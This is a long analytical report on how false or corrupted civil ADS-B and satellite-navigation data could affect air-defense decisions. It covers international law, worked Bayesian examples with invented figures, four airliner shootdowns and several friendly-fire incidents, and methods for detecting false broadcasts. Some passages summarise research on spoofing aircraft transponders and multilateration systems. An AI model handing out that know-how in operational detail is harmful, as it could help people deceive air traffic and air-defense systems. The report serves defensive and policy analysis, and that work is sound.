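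In peacetime, the defender is under stricter rules. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. Both SCSPI and Valencia cite the case because Soviet forces had mistaken the airliner for an American RC-135. The following year, ICAO's member states adopted Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which came into force in 1998. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and to avoid endangering the people on board during an interception. If an aircraft enters a state's airspace without permission, the state may order it to land, and the aircraft must comply.

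Article 3 *bis* protects an aircraft because it is civil, whatever its transponder transmits. A real airliner keeps its full protection even if its address is duplicated or corrupted, and a military drone gets none from this article by posing as a cargo jet. Outside war, though, the UN Charter still restricts the use of force against another state's military aircraft, particularly in international airspace. Collin Koh, whose comments appear in RSIS's *US-China Tensions* (2020), said that a country at peace would not use its air defenses until it had clearly confirmed an aircraft's identity.

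The article does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defense against an armed attack, and the Chicago Convention allows states at war freedom of action. Once a war begins, an airliner's protection therefore depends largely on the duties to verify targets and to presume civilian status when in doubt. Where software assigns identities automatically, the people who set its criteria make part of the judgment about whether an aircraft is civilian before they know which aircraft will appear.

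## Could false civil data change an engagement decision?

False civil data could change a decision to fire if they alter a track's label and nobody corrects it in time. If a system labels every track with a valid civil broadcast as neutral, a disguised attacker will keep that label until other evidence overrides it. If the system instead marks every position mismatch as suspect, an airliner that has flown through GNSS spoofing may look like a threat.

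Radar, IFF and people can each stop false civil data from changing an engagement decision. Outsiders can't easily judge how often they would, because armed forces rarely publish how their systems weigh civil data. Past engagements, including four in which air defenses hit airliners, provide some evidence.

### From a false report to a decision to fire

If false data change a track's label, the effect depends on the orders in force. Under "weapons tight", changing a track from hostile to neutral forbids firing at it. An airliner that has lost its civil label is in much more danger under "weapons free". In either case, the false label affects the decision only if the crew acts on it before another source contradicts it.

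A ghost aircraft is unlikely to draw fire, because a radar-guided missile would have no echo to follow. The ghost would mostly waste the crew's time or send a fighter to empty sky. Disguised attackers and spoofed airliners matter more because they are real aircraft, and a crew could wrongly spare the attacker or hit the airliner.

McCallie wrote three scenarios in 2011 to show how attacks on ADS-B might affect the military and homeland defense. Two of them concern true data that reveal too much. In one, foreign agents in Florida learn the address of an F-35, and their government uses it to study the fighter's training flights. The other builds on a real case from that year, in which a Dutch radio enthusiast identified and followed aircraft taking part in the air campaign over Libya.

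In the remaining scenario, terrorists use false data to create ghost aircraft around five East Coast airports, including both of Washington's, during the 2025 holiday season. Visibility is poor and the airliners are carrying little spare fuel. Airports close, flights divert, and pilots and controllers stop trusting their screens.

None of the scenarios ends with an air-defense unit firing. But in the airport scenario, diverted airliners would leave their planned routes, some of them near the capital's heavily protected airspace. Defenders would then be unable to rely on either flight plans or ADS-B to identify aircraft, a consequence McCallie does not pursue.

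McCallie pointed out that an attacker may not need anyone to believe the false data, since making people unsure which data to trust could be enough. He also expected the effect to depend heavily on circumstances. A ghost aircraft over the Midwest on a clear day might hardly matter, while one near a crowded airport in bad weather could cause serious disruption. Circumstances probably matter in air defense too, where an unexplained track is a much bigger problem during a drone attack than on a quiet afternoon.

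### NORAD's dependence on civil radar

GAO's 2018 report dealt more directly with air defense. NORAD expected to benefit from accurate ADS-B positions, but the FAA saw ADS-B as a chance to save money by retiring some of its secondary radars, and NORAD relied on their data. NORAD and Pentagon officials warned that retiring these radars would put air defense at greater risk wherever ADS-B was unavailable or under attack. Fewer radars would also provide fewer independent measurements to compare with a false ADS-B report.

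FAA officials replied that they would keep every primary radar, all the high-altitude secondary radars, and the low-altitude ones near at least 30 major airports. Keeping the primary radars greatly limits the problem of ghost aircraft, but it helps less at low altitude, where terrain and the curve of the Earth hide aircraft from a distant radar. NORAD and the Pentagon had not received an updated plan for the radar retirements since 2012.

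GAO also found that the FAA and the Pentagon had identified a possible countermeasure to false ADS-B messages. As of November 2017 they had not tested it or scheduled a test.

GAO has since closed its recommendations as implemented. Its follow-up describes an agreement the Pentagon and the FAA signed in August 2018, and arrangements from 2019 that let some military aircraft fly without broadcasting ADS-B. The Pentagon also told GAO about further work on cyberattack and electronic warfare, but GAO gives no details.

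The measures GAO describes mainly stop outsiders from tracking military flights. They don't show that the defense can recognize a forged message, and GAO mentions no test of the countermeasure from 2017. Because of these measures, more friendly military aircraft may now fly over the United States without ADS-B, so a missing broadcast there is weaker evidence of a threat.

Since 2018, two larger changes abroad have affected how reliable civil broadcasts are as evidence. Airliners near several war zones now often broadcast wrong positions, and a Chinese military drone has flown under the identities of real civil aircraft.

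### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a defense observes 50,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile aircraft and the rest are airliners. Before the defense considers any evidence, the odds that a particular track is hostile are 1 to 499. As with the missing IFF reply, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability of the evidence if the track is hostile, divided by its probability if the track is an airliner.

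A valid civil broadcast here means a correctly formatted message with a registered civil identity, whether or not its position is right. Suppose 98 percent of airliners send one. If only 2 percent of hostile aircraft do, the odds of hostility given the broadcast are

(1/499) × (0.02/0.98) ≈ 1 in 24,000

If attackers take up the disguise and 60 percent of them send one, the odds become

(1/499) × (0.60/0.98) ≈ 1 in 800

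The odds that a track was hostile were about 1 in 500 before checking its broadcast, so a valid civil broadcast provides little reassurance in the second case. A rule that clears every track with such a broadcast would clear 2 of the 100 hostile aircraft in the first case and 60 in the second.

Now suppose that half of the hostile aircraft show a mismatch between the reported position and the radar. If only 0.1 percent of airliners show one, the odds are

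(1/499) × (0.50/0.001) ≈ 1 to 1

so the chance that a mismatched track is hostile is about 50 percent. If interference causes mismatches on 30 percent of airliners, the odds are

(1/499) × (0.50/0.30) ≈ 1 in 300

and the chance falls to about 0.3 percent.

| Evidence | Assumption | Hostile tracks with it | Airliners with it | Odds or chance of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid civil broadcast | 2% of hostile aircraft send one | 2 | 48,902 | About 1 in 24,000 |
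| Valid civil broadcast | 60% of hostile aircraft send one | 60 | 48,902 | About 1 in 800 |
| Position mismatch | 0.1% of airliners show one | 50 | 50 | About 50% |
| Position mismatch | 30% of airliners show one | 50 | 14,970 | About 0.3% |

A rule tuned on clean data, in which few attackers pose as airliners and few airliners report wrong positions, can underestimate or overestimate danger when those conditions change. If attackers start using civil identities, the rule underestimates the danger of a track with a civil broadcast by a factor of about 30. If interference starts, the rule treats a mismatched track as equally likely to be an attacker or an airliner, although 299 out of 300 such tracks are airliners.

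Retuning the rule for interference would fix this only where there is interference. Where signals are clean, the retuned rule would screen out mismatches that deserve attention. The software, or the officer using it, therefore needs an estimate of how common false positions are in that area at that time.

The proportion of hostile aircraft can change too. Armed forces often interfere with satellite navigation because they expect an attack, so mismatches and attackers may become more common at the same time. If one track in 50 were hostile, instead of one in 500, and 30 percent of airliners showed a mismatch, the chance that a mismatched track was hostile would be about 3 percent. That is ten times the chance at one in 500, but still far below the 50 percent that the rule tuned on clean data would give.

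Software can also make the error worse by counting one fault twice. A spoofed GPS position may both disagree with the radar and put the airliner far from its planned route. If the software multiplies the odds once for each discrepancy, it treats them as independent evidence, although both come from the same false position.

### What radar, IFF and people can prevent

One argument against a large effect is that a military unit normally aims with its own sensors, so a false ADS-B position should not send a missile to the wrong place. Comparing ADS-B reports with radar echoes also protects well against ghost aircraft, which don't exist, but not against a real aircraft using a false identity.

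Encrypted IFF protects friendly military aircraft, but neither airliners nor enemy aircraft can answer it. Better IFF would therefore prevent some friendly fire without making it easier to tell a civil aircraft with corrupted data from a disguised attacker.

Human checks could do more to catch false data. A former US Air Force fighter pilot described the usual sequence in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A pilot on an air-defense mission first interrogates the other aircraft and, if no friendly reply comes back, goes to look at it. Even an aircraft with its transponder off has to show hostile intent before anyone engages it, he said. A fighter pilot following this sequence would correctly identify by sight both a spoofed airliner and an attack drone broadcasting a cargo jet's address.

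Peacetime experience also supports the skeptics. Many airliners around the Baltic have broadcast corrupted positions, and none of the surrounding states has shot one down. But controllers there know about the interference, and air-defense crews are not constantly expecting an attack. Neither condition is certain to hold in a war.

Time is the main limit on human checks. An airliner at 250 meters a second covers 100 kilometers in less than seven minutes, which may not be long enough for a fighter to take off and reach it. Training and equipment also affect these checks. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the error.

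### Four airliners

Official investigations cover all four airliner cases below, though the one into Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 is unfinished. In two of the cases, the aircraft's own civil data appear to have been correct.

| Flight | Civil data from the aircraft | False or missing data on the defender's side |
|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Some of the crew's radioed positions were wrong | No confirmed identity; commanders assumed it was a spy plane |
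| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The transponder sent its correct civil code | A military code from another source; wrong reports that it was descending |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | No known error | A wrong direction of flight; a warning that never reached the command center |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Position corrupted, then missing | Not public |

**Korean Air Lines 007**, a Boeing 747, drifted far north of its route from Anchorage to Seoul and entered Soviet airspace. ICAO reopened its investigation after Russia released the flight recorders, and concluded in 1993 that the autopilot had been holding a constant magnetic heading instead of following the planned route. The crew did not notice. Airliners did not yet have ADS-B, but the crew gave false position reports by radio, saying they had passed waypoints when some were more than 150 kilometers away.

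However, the false positions do not explain the shooting, because Soviet commanders were not relying on them. The commanders had been tracking an American RC-135 in the area and mistook the airliner for another RC-135. The fighter pilot told his controller that the target was not responding to IFF, but this was no evidence against its being an airliner. ICAO found that the Soviet side did not make every effort to identify the aircraft and did not try to call it on the emergency frequency.

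On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing along an established air route and sending a civil transponder code, but the ship's crew also attributed to it a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the military code had probably come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the joint civil and military airport the airliner had just left. An operator had set the ship's interrogator to listen at that distance and had not moved the setting as the airliner flew on, so the ship assigned a genuine code to the wrong track.

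Crew members also reported that the aircraft was descending toward them, while the ship's recordings showed it climbing. Fogarty attributed the misreading largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, as the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The flight had left 27 minutes late, so the timetable was less useful for identifying it. The ship launched its missiles only about seven minutes after the aircraft took off.

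Of these cases, Iran Air 655 best supports the argument that one wrong identity can affect a decision to fire. However, the false information made an airliner look military, and nobody had forged it. The case also weakens the idea that true civil data are enough to protect an airliner, since the ship's crew had the correct code and fired anyway.

A missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Flight 752, a Boeing 737, minutes after it left Tehran on January 8, 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that soldiers had moved the missile unit and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but it appeared to the operator as a target approaching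 Tehran.

According to the Iranian report, the operator tried to notify his command center, but the message did not get through, and he fired without approval. Canada's forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shooting, but called Iran's official account misleading. The claim of an alignment error comes mainly from Iran, the state responsible for the shooting.

If the account is right, the false data came from the defender's own sensor. Comparing the radar with ADS-B could have revealed the problem, because the radar would have shown every airliner in view in the wrong direction. But a mismatch does not show which position is wrong, so a rule that always treats the radar as correct would have marked each of those airliners as suspicious.

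### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

The fourth airliner is the closest case to what people fear from satellite-navigation interference. On December 25, 2024, an Embraer 190 flew from Baku to Grozny, in Russia, while Russian air defense was active against Ukrainian drones. The Week's *Holes in plane's tailfin* (2024) quotes a Flightradar24 post saying that strong jamming had made the aircraft "transmit bad ADS-B data". Flightradar24 lost the aircraft's signal at 04:40 UTC.

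The aircraft was hit at 05:13, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025), which summarizes Kazakhstan's preliminary report. Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau* shows that messages resumed in the same minute, but without positions. Valid positions returned only at 06:07, when the damaged aircraft was far from where it was hit, over the Caspian Sea or near its eastern shore. It crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 people; 29 survived.

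Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash* gives more of the preliminary findings. The captain had decided to return to Baku because of bad weather when the cockpit recorder picked up two external sounds, 24 seconds apart. All three hydraulic systems failed within about 21 seconds of the first sound. At 05:21:42, eight minutes after the main controls failed, a liaison officer told Grozny that "Operation Carpet" was under way. Carpet is the Russian code name for clearing civil aircraft from an area.

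Responsibility has become clearer since then. Three days after the crash, an AFP report in Fortune, *Putin apologizes to Azerbaijan and admits Russian air defense was working* (2024), said Putin had not accepted responsibility. In October 2025 he told Azerbaijan's president that two Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft, and mentioned technical faults in the air-defense system. In April 2026, *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* (Петрова, 2026) reported that the two foreign ministries had settled the case and agreed on compensation. Daryo's *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released*, a brief automated summary, says a 2026 statement attributed the crash to an unintentional action by Russia's defense system.

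The technical investigators have been more cautious. In their interim findings of December 2025, Kazakhstan's investigators said that warhead elements had presumably caused the damage but that they could not establish where the warhead came from (OC Media, *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*). In March 2026 Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister promised a step-by-step account within a few months (Report, *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, 2026). The transport ministry was still working on that account in May (1news.az, *Astana continues investigation into AZAL crash*), and in October Trend was still citing the preliminary report.

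It is unclear whether the loss of ADS-B positions contributed to the decision to fire. The RNT Foundation, a US advocacy group for resilient navigation, suggests a connection in *Dozens dead, GPS interference a factor* (2024), writing that ADS-B tells users of anti-aircraft weapons which aircraft are which. Some air-defense units may use it that way, but the group offers no evidence that the unit that fired did.

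Armada International's *Someone had Blundered* asks whether the airliner looked like an unidentified track and hence a possible target. It also asks why nobody in the local air-defense command was listening to air traffic control. An ordinary aviation radio with a well-placed antenna would have picked up conversations with the crew. ICAO's investigators made a similar criticism after Iran Air 655 was shot down, finding that the American warships could not monitor civil air traffic control frequencies apart from the emergency channel.

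Someone tracked the airliner well enough to bring two missiles close to it, so the missile crew probably lacked correct information about its identity or altitude, or misunderstood what it was doing. According to Report, electronic warfare had made the airliner disappear from radar over Russia. That could be true of a civil display that depended on the transponder, but not of every sensor the missile crew had.

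Poor coordination might explain the shooting without any false civil data. The airspace warning came after the hits, which would fit poor communications. There is also weak evidence from a leaked anonymous letter, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published with an audio recording in July 2025. According to MCAC's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025), the material purports to show that the Russian military ordered the strike and that its communications equipment was deficient.

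The missing positions may have removed one chance to recognize an airliner, but the missile crew may never have had ADS-B or may have ignored it. A recording of the unit's display and the orders it received would show which happened. The flight shows that corrupted civil data and a mistaken engagement can occur together, but not that one caused the other.

### Friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait

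Defenders have also misidentified friendly aircraft in cases with no publicly established link to false civil data. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Another battery locked on to an American F-16.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, examined these cases in a classified report. According to SpaceNews, which read the public summary, the panel found that the Patriot operated largely on its own and that the Army trained its operators to trust the software. The equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already made this obvious, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

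Links between sensors were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The panel recommended involving operators more, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could take a larger part in the decision without adding much delay.

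The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles. These figures suggest that real threats can be even rarer than the one in 500 in the invented example, though they don't count what any one battery tracked. When threats are that rare, even a low misclassification rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. The operators who had learned to trust the software were poorly placed to recognize those false alarms.

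The latest case happened over Kuwait on the third day of the 2026 war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Valduga (2026) reported in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that the Congressional Research Service also lists the losses as friendly fire.

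People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 probably shot down the three US F-15Es. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country. US officials did not confirm either account, and it was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. If a fighter pilot did fire, the shooting weakens the case for relying on visual checks to catch mistakes, since the pilot either did not make one or misidentified three large twin-engined jets.

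### Has forged ADS-B caused an engagement?

No public evidence shows that forged ADS-B caused an engagement in any of these cases. Korean Air Lines 007 and Iran Air 655 were shot down before ADS-B was in use. According to the published findings, the Ukrainian airliner was shot down because of problems with the missile unit's alignment and communications. Flight 8243 involved interference with the aircraft's own navigation, not forged messages. For the fighters, the known or suspected causes are failures of IFF, software, training or judgment.

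An unpublished case could still exist, because armed forces often classify their investigations and a commander who sent a fighter after an aircraft that didn't exist would have little reason to announce it. Public records are also more likely to include a mistaken shootdown than a mistaken decision to hold fire. A destroyed airliner leaves wreckage, grieving families and an international inquiry, while a disguised reconnaissance drone that a defender leaves alone may leave no trace. Counts of past shootdowns are therefore very weak evidence of how often a false civil identity has persuaded a crew not to fire.

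## How can false civil data be detected?

Every check for false civil data compares a broadcast with something the sender does not fully control, such as a radar echo, the signal's arrival time or the way a type of aircraft flies. Most test the reported position, so they can expose ghost aircraft and many corrupted civil reports but do little to detect a military aircraft that reports its true position under a false civil identity.

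| Check | Ghost aircraft | False civil identity, true position | Corrupted civil report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary radar | Yes, where the radar has coverage | No | Yes, if the position error is large enough |
| Multilateration | Yes, against a simple forgery | No | Yes, for a wrong position |
| Signal strength and direction | Often | No | Often, for a wrong position |
| Consistency of motion | Only a crude forgery | No | Sudden jumps, but not slow drift |
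| Quality values | No | No | Mostly jamming |
| Agreement among nearby aircraft | No | No | Yes, if it affects several aircraft |
| Flight plan and aircraft type | If nobody expects such a flight | Sometimes | Large errors and some wrong identities |
| Authentication | Yes | Only if the aircraft lacks a valid key | No |

### Comparison with radar

Primary radar is the most independent check because it doesn't rely on anything the aircraft transmits. It exposes ghost aircraft wherever it has good coverage, but a radar match confirms an aircraft's position without confirming its identity.

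The comparison is limited by the radar's own accuracy. If a radar measures bearings to within 0.1 degrees, its uncertainty at a range of 200 kilometers is about 350 meters to either side. The comparison would therefore reveal a report that is 3 kilometers off but not one that is 300 meters off.

If radar shows no echo at an aircraft's reported position, the aircraft may not exist, it may be flying too low for the radar to detect, or it may be a spoofed airliner that is somewhere else. GNSS spoofing usually leaves the pressure altitude correct, so an unexplained echo elsewhere at the reported height would point to a spoofed airliner.

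Secondary radar allows a more direct check, because the software can compare the position the radar measures for a 24-bit address with the position in the ADS-B message. This works only if nobody is also forging the replies to the radar.

### Multilateration

Multilateration starts from the difference in a signal's arrival time at two receivers:

difference in distance = speed of light × difference in arrival time

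If a message reaches receiver A 100 microseconds before receiver B, the transmitter is 30 kilometers closer to A. On a flat map, all the points that fit this difference form a curve. A third receiver gives a second curve, and the transmitter is where the two curves cross. A fourth receiver makes it possible to find the altitude as well. The receivers' clocks must agree to within a few nanoseconds, and networks often synchronize them using GPS.

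For a ghost sent from a single site, the result is the forger's location. For a spoofed airliner, it is the airliner's real position.

In September 2019, a US Air Force T-38 jet broadcast false tracks over a Californian test range and changed its own identity in flight. *A Limited Demonstration of ADS-B Security* (Burfeind, Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) compares how two public tracking websites displayed the same moment. Flightradar24 showed only the false tracks. ADSBExchange also showed the jet's real position, because its network had located the jet's ordinary transponder by multilateration. It would have lost the signal that revealed the jet if that transponder had been off.

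Satellites can do the same over oceans and deserts. The company Aireon has ADS-B receivers on 66 satellites and calculates an aircraft's position from the arrival times and frequencies of its signals. It flags reports more than 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometers) from the calculated position, according to PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026), a white paper based on Aireon's data. In July 2025, an aircraft over Myanmar appeared for about four minutes in airspace controlled from Melbourne, more than 3,000 miles away, and Aireon flagged it. The paper promotes Aireon's service and gives no rate of false alarms or missed cases.

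Multilateration can itself be deceived. Senn, Tresoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Spoofing of Real-World Aircraft Multilateration*, set up two commercial systems with nine receivers at five sites. An attack that had worked in earlier laboratory research failed against both. The team then developed one that worked, but it took considerably more effort than ordinary ADS-B spoofing because it required several closely coordinated transmitters. About 80 percent of the false aircraft positions calculated by one system, and 90 percent by the other, were within 200 meters of where the team intended. Both manufacturers confirmed that their systems could not distinguish these signals from real ones by arrival time.

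The researchers transmitted inside shielded boxes beside the receivers, so their signals did not have to overcome distance or obstacles. The receivers were also picking up live traffic, which made the test more realistic than one on an isolated receiver.

Moving a real aircraft's track was harder to hide. The displayed position jittered between the true and false tracks, and the system removed the mark it normally gives verified positions. An operator would know that something was wrong but not which track to believe. Even a single transmitter sending false ADS-B positions could make the system remove the mark from a real aircraft, although the system still calculated the aircraft's position correctly. An air-defense rule that treated "unverified" as suspicious would therefore let a forger cast doubt on an airliner.

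The other system's map showed ADS-B positions whenever they were available, even when the system had also calculated a position by multilateration. As with the tracking websites, multilateration helps an operator only if the software uses the calculated position.

Senn and colleagues write that multilateration is replacing traditional radar in many countries. A network that keeps primary radar can run a check that forged transponder messages cannot pass, however many transmitters the forger has.

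### Signal strength, direction and frequency

A single receiver can also check an aircraft's reported position against the strength of its signal. Received power falls with the square of distance, so the signal from an aircraft approaching from 200 to 50 kilometers should become about 16 times stronger. The signal for a false aircraft, broadcast at constant power from a fixed site, would not strengthen in this way.

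Real aircraft don't follow this rule closely, because their transmitters differ and the aircraft's body can block the antenna. In the Air Force test, receivers 10 nautical miles from the jet lost 31 percent of its messages when it flew away from them and 84 percent when it flew toward them. Burfeind and colleagues suspected that the antenna or its installation caused the difference. Such a large difference at the same distance suggests signal strength is weak evidence on its own.

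The signal's direction is usually more useful. A set of antennas can measure the bearing from which a signal arrives, so a false signal sent from the south cannot easily pass for an aircraft in the north. But a bearing does not give the distance, so it will not expose a transmitter that is in the same direction as the reported position.

The frequency of a received signal gives some information about the transmitter's speed. An airliner approaching at 250 meters a second raises the received frequency by about 900 hertz at the ADS-B frequency of 1,090 megahertz. Transponders' transmitting frequencies differ by much more than that, so a useful check has to compare the frequencies measured at several receivers or follow the change over time.

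None of these measurements identifies an aircraft's owner. The closest is a transponder "fingerprint", the small peculiarities in a transponder's signal. It might reveal that an address has moved to different equipment, but only if someone has already recorded the genuine transponder. The fingerprint also changes when an airline replaces a faulty transponder.

The German company SeRo Systems sells a system that combines arrival times, frequencies, signal power and fingerprints. SeRo says it tested the system with its partner Nexteon Technologies on July 26, 2021, with the FAA's assistance. A spoofing device aboard an aircraft transmitted during a 30-minute flight. According to the company, the system detected the spoofing in real time, sent alerts and kept showing the correct position.

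SeRo describes the test both as spoofing the aircraft's GPS and as using an ADS-B spoofing device. These are different attacks, and only the first would have deceived the aircraft's navigation receiver. SeRo does not report how many messages were missed or how many false alarms occurred, so the flight shows only that the system could work once, under conditions its developers had helped to arrange.

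*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) reports that checking signal power, arrival time and angle can substantially improve the detection of fabricated replies, but that no globally standardized method can validate the messages within the time and compatibility limits of commercial avionics.

### Impossible jumps and slow drift

Software can also compare an aircraft's reports with one another:

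apparent speed = distance between two reported positions ÷ time between them

If an aircraft's reported position jumps 300 kilometers in one second, its apparent speed is about 1,200 times that of an airliner. No aircraft can fly that fast, so at least one of the position reports is wrong.

Now suppose that spoofing shifts the reported position sideways by only 5 meters a second. After ten minutes the error is

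5 meters a second × 600 seconds = 3,000 meters

The position never jumps. For an airliner flying at 250 meters a second, the sideways drift changes the apparent course by about 1.1 degrees and barely changes the apparent speed. If the drift is along the route instead, the apparent speed changes by 2 percent, which a shift in the wind could also cause.

The error passes the 370-meter containment radius in the US rule after 74 seconds, yet each report is consistent with the one before. A check against an outside measurement can catch the drift, but it may take some time. The radar in the earlier example should show it clearly within ten minutes. The error would take more than 18 minutes to reach Aireon's threshold of 5.6 kilometers.

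Even jumps need careful handling, because a receiver with a bad clock can make an honest aircraft appear to leap forward. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, designed a three-step method to remove these false alarms:

- The software selects reports with an apparent speed above 650 meters a second.
- It draws a smooth curve through the same aircraft's neighboring reports, leaving out the suspect one. It keeps the suspect report only if it is unusually far both from the curve and from the previous position.
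- It looks for groups of such reports, from at least two aircraft, that are close together in space and time. It requires larger groups where traffic is dense.

They applied the method to 607 million reports from Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026. A notice to pilots warned of unreliable GPS around Incheon, South Korea, from December 29 to January 31. The method found no groups in the four weeks before that period, 250 during it and 19 in the four weeks after. Using the same jumps, an earlier method found 56 groups before, 47 during and 30 after. The newer method's second step mattered most, rejecting about 94 percent of the 54,309 apparent jumps during the warning period.

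The match with the notice is good evidence that the method responds to real interference. The match does not give an error rate, because the notice covers five weeks and does not record which aircraft received false signals, or when. The 19 later groups could be false alarms or interference that outlasted the notice. The first step selects only extreme speeds, so it would exclude the drift of 5 meters a second.

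Motion checks detect a false aircraft only if its creator was careless with its motion data. Magazu's false aircraft, which moved across the screen while showing a speed of zero, would have failed such a check. A false aircraft that copies an ordinary flight would pass, and so would a real military aircraft, because its movements are always physically possible.

### Quality values and nearby aircraft

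The quality values that aircraft broadcast with their positions are a poor test for spoofing. Of the 3,065 reports that Park and colleagues confirmed as anomalies during the warning period, 99.5 percent still had an integrity value (NIC) of 7 or higher, and 99.7 percent met the US standard for accuracy (NACp). A filter based on either value would have missed almost all of them. These percentages apply only to sudden jumps, so they are consistent with the evidence that jamming usually lowers the values. Some spoofing also lowers them, as it did over Myanmar, where Aireon's combined quality score swung between normal and zero.

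Data from nearby aircraft can help explain an anomaly. If several airliners report false positions in the same area at the same time, interference is much more likely than a separate fault or deception on each. On January 5, 2026, Park and colleagues found anomalies on 6 of 14 aircraft in an area south of Seoul. The other 8 showed none, possibly because their navigation equipment was different. An air-defense crew therefore should not conclude that an airliner's data is deliberately false just because a nearby airliner's data looks normal.

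The number of aircraft that must report a low NIC at the same time to indicate interference depends on the size of the area and the traffic in it. In a busy region, one low value is routine. Shin and Son (2026), in *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations*, examined a large region around the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the US military announces its GPS jamming tests in advance. Outside the announced periods, at least one aircraft had a NIC of 6 or lower in 49 percent of the seconds examined, but at least four did in only 2.4 percent.

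Shin and Son used these data to test a detector that does not depend on aircraft. CYGNSS is a group of eight NASA satellites that pick up GPS signals reflected from the Earth, mainly to measure wind over the ocean. A reflected signal cannot arrive sooner than the shortest path allows. Anything a satellite receives earlier should be background noise, which increases when there is a jammer on the ground.

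Each satellite measures four reflections at once, and a jammer may affect only one or two of them. The detector therefore uses the highest of the four noise values instead of their average. It raises an alarm only if the value stays high for ten seconds or another satellite also measures high noise.

For May 1–24, 2025, Shin and Son counted interference as present when a jamming test was scheduled and at least four aircraft had a low NIC, which gave 6,148 seconds of interference. The detector found 59.5 percent of those seconds, and a detector that used the average found 53.2 percent. Neither produced a false alarm in 93,098 seconds outside the scheduled periods.

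Shin and Son acknowledge that these rates compare two detectors and do not measure how well either finds interference in general. They left out 34,693 seconds when a test was scheduled but too few aircraft were affected, so weak jamming may be much harder to find. Their comparison also would not count spoofing as interference if it left the NIC high. The satellites also stay at low latitudes, far from the Baltic.

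Knowing that an area has interference would help an air-defense crew decide how much to trust ADS-B positions there, but it would not be enough to identify which aircraft's report was false. An attacker flying through the area could also benefit, because a crew that expects mismatches is less likely to investigate his.

### A detector trained on simulated attacks

Machine learning can combine many weak clues without a network of new receivers. In *A Machine Learning Approach for the Detection of Injection Attacks*, Price, Ould Slimane and colleagues (2023) added simulated attacks to one hour of real ADS-B traffic from within 50 kilometers of New York's Kennedy airport. The attacks changed an aircraft's path, gradually changed its speed or created ghost aircraft around it. The resulting dataset had 7,978 genuine samples and 9,612 false ones.

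They trained six kinds of model on 70 percent of the samples and tested them on the rest. The best was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on how to classify each sample. It classified 99.05 percent of the test samples correctly, with a false-alarm rate of 0.76 percent and a miss rate of 1.10 percent.

That false-alarm rate would be high in service. An airliner sends about two position messages a second, so if each had an independent 0.76 percent chance of a false alarm, every genuine aircraft would trigger one about once a minute. A working system would have to combine evidence from many messages before alerting anyone. Errors on the same aircraft also tend to repeat, which would make some aircraft look false for long periods.

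The simulated attacks may also have been easier to spot than real ones. The software gave the ghosts random headings and speeds from 1 to 300 meters a second, and few aircraft near an airport fly like that. Price and colleagues calculated signal strength and frequency from formulas instead of measuring them, so the test does not show whether the model would detect a real forger's signal. They do not report testing the model on data from another airport or another day, or on a kind of attack missing from the training data.

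### Flight plans and aircraft types

Flight plans and aircraft registers are the main civil evidence against a false identity. The defense can use an aircraft's transmitted address to look up its registration and type, then compare that type's size and performance with what it observes. Analysts used this check to expose the Chinese drone that posed as a cargo jet, but it is weaker when the borrowed identity belongs to an aircraft similar to the one using it.

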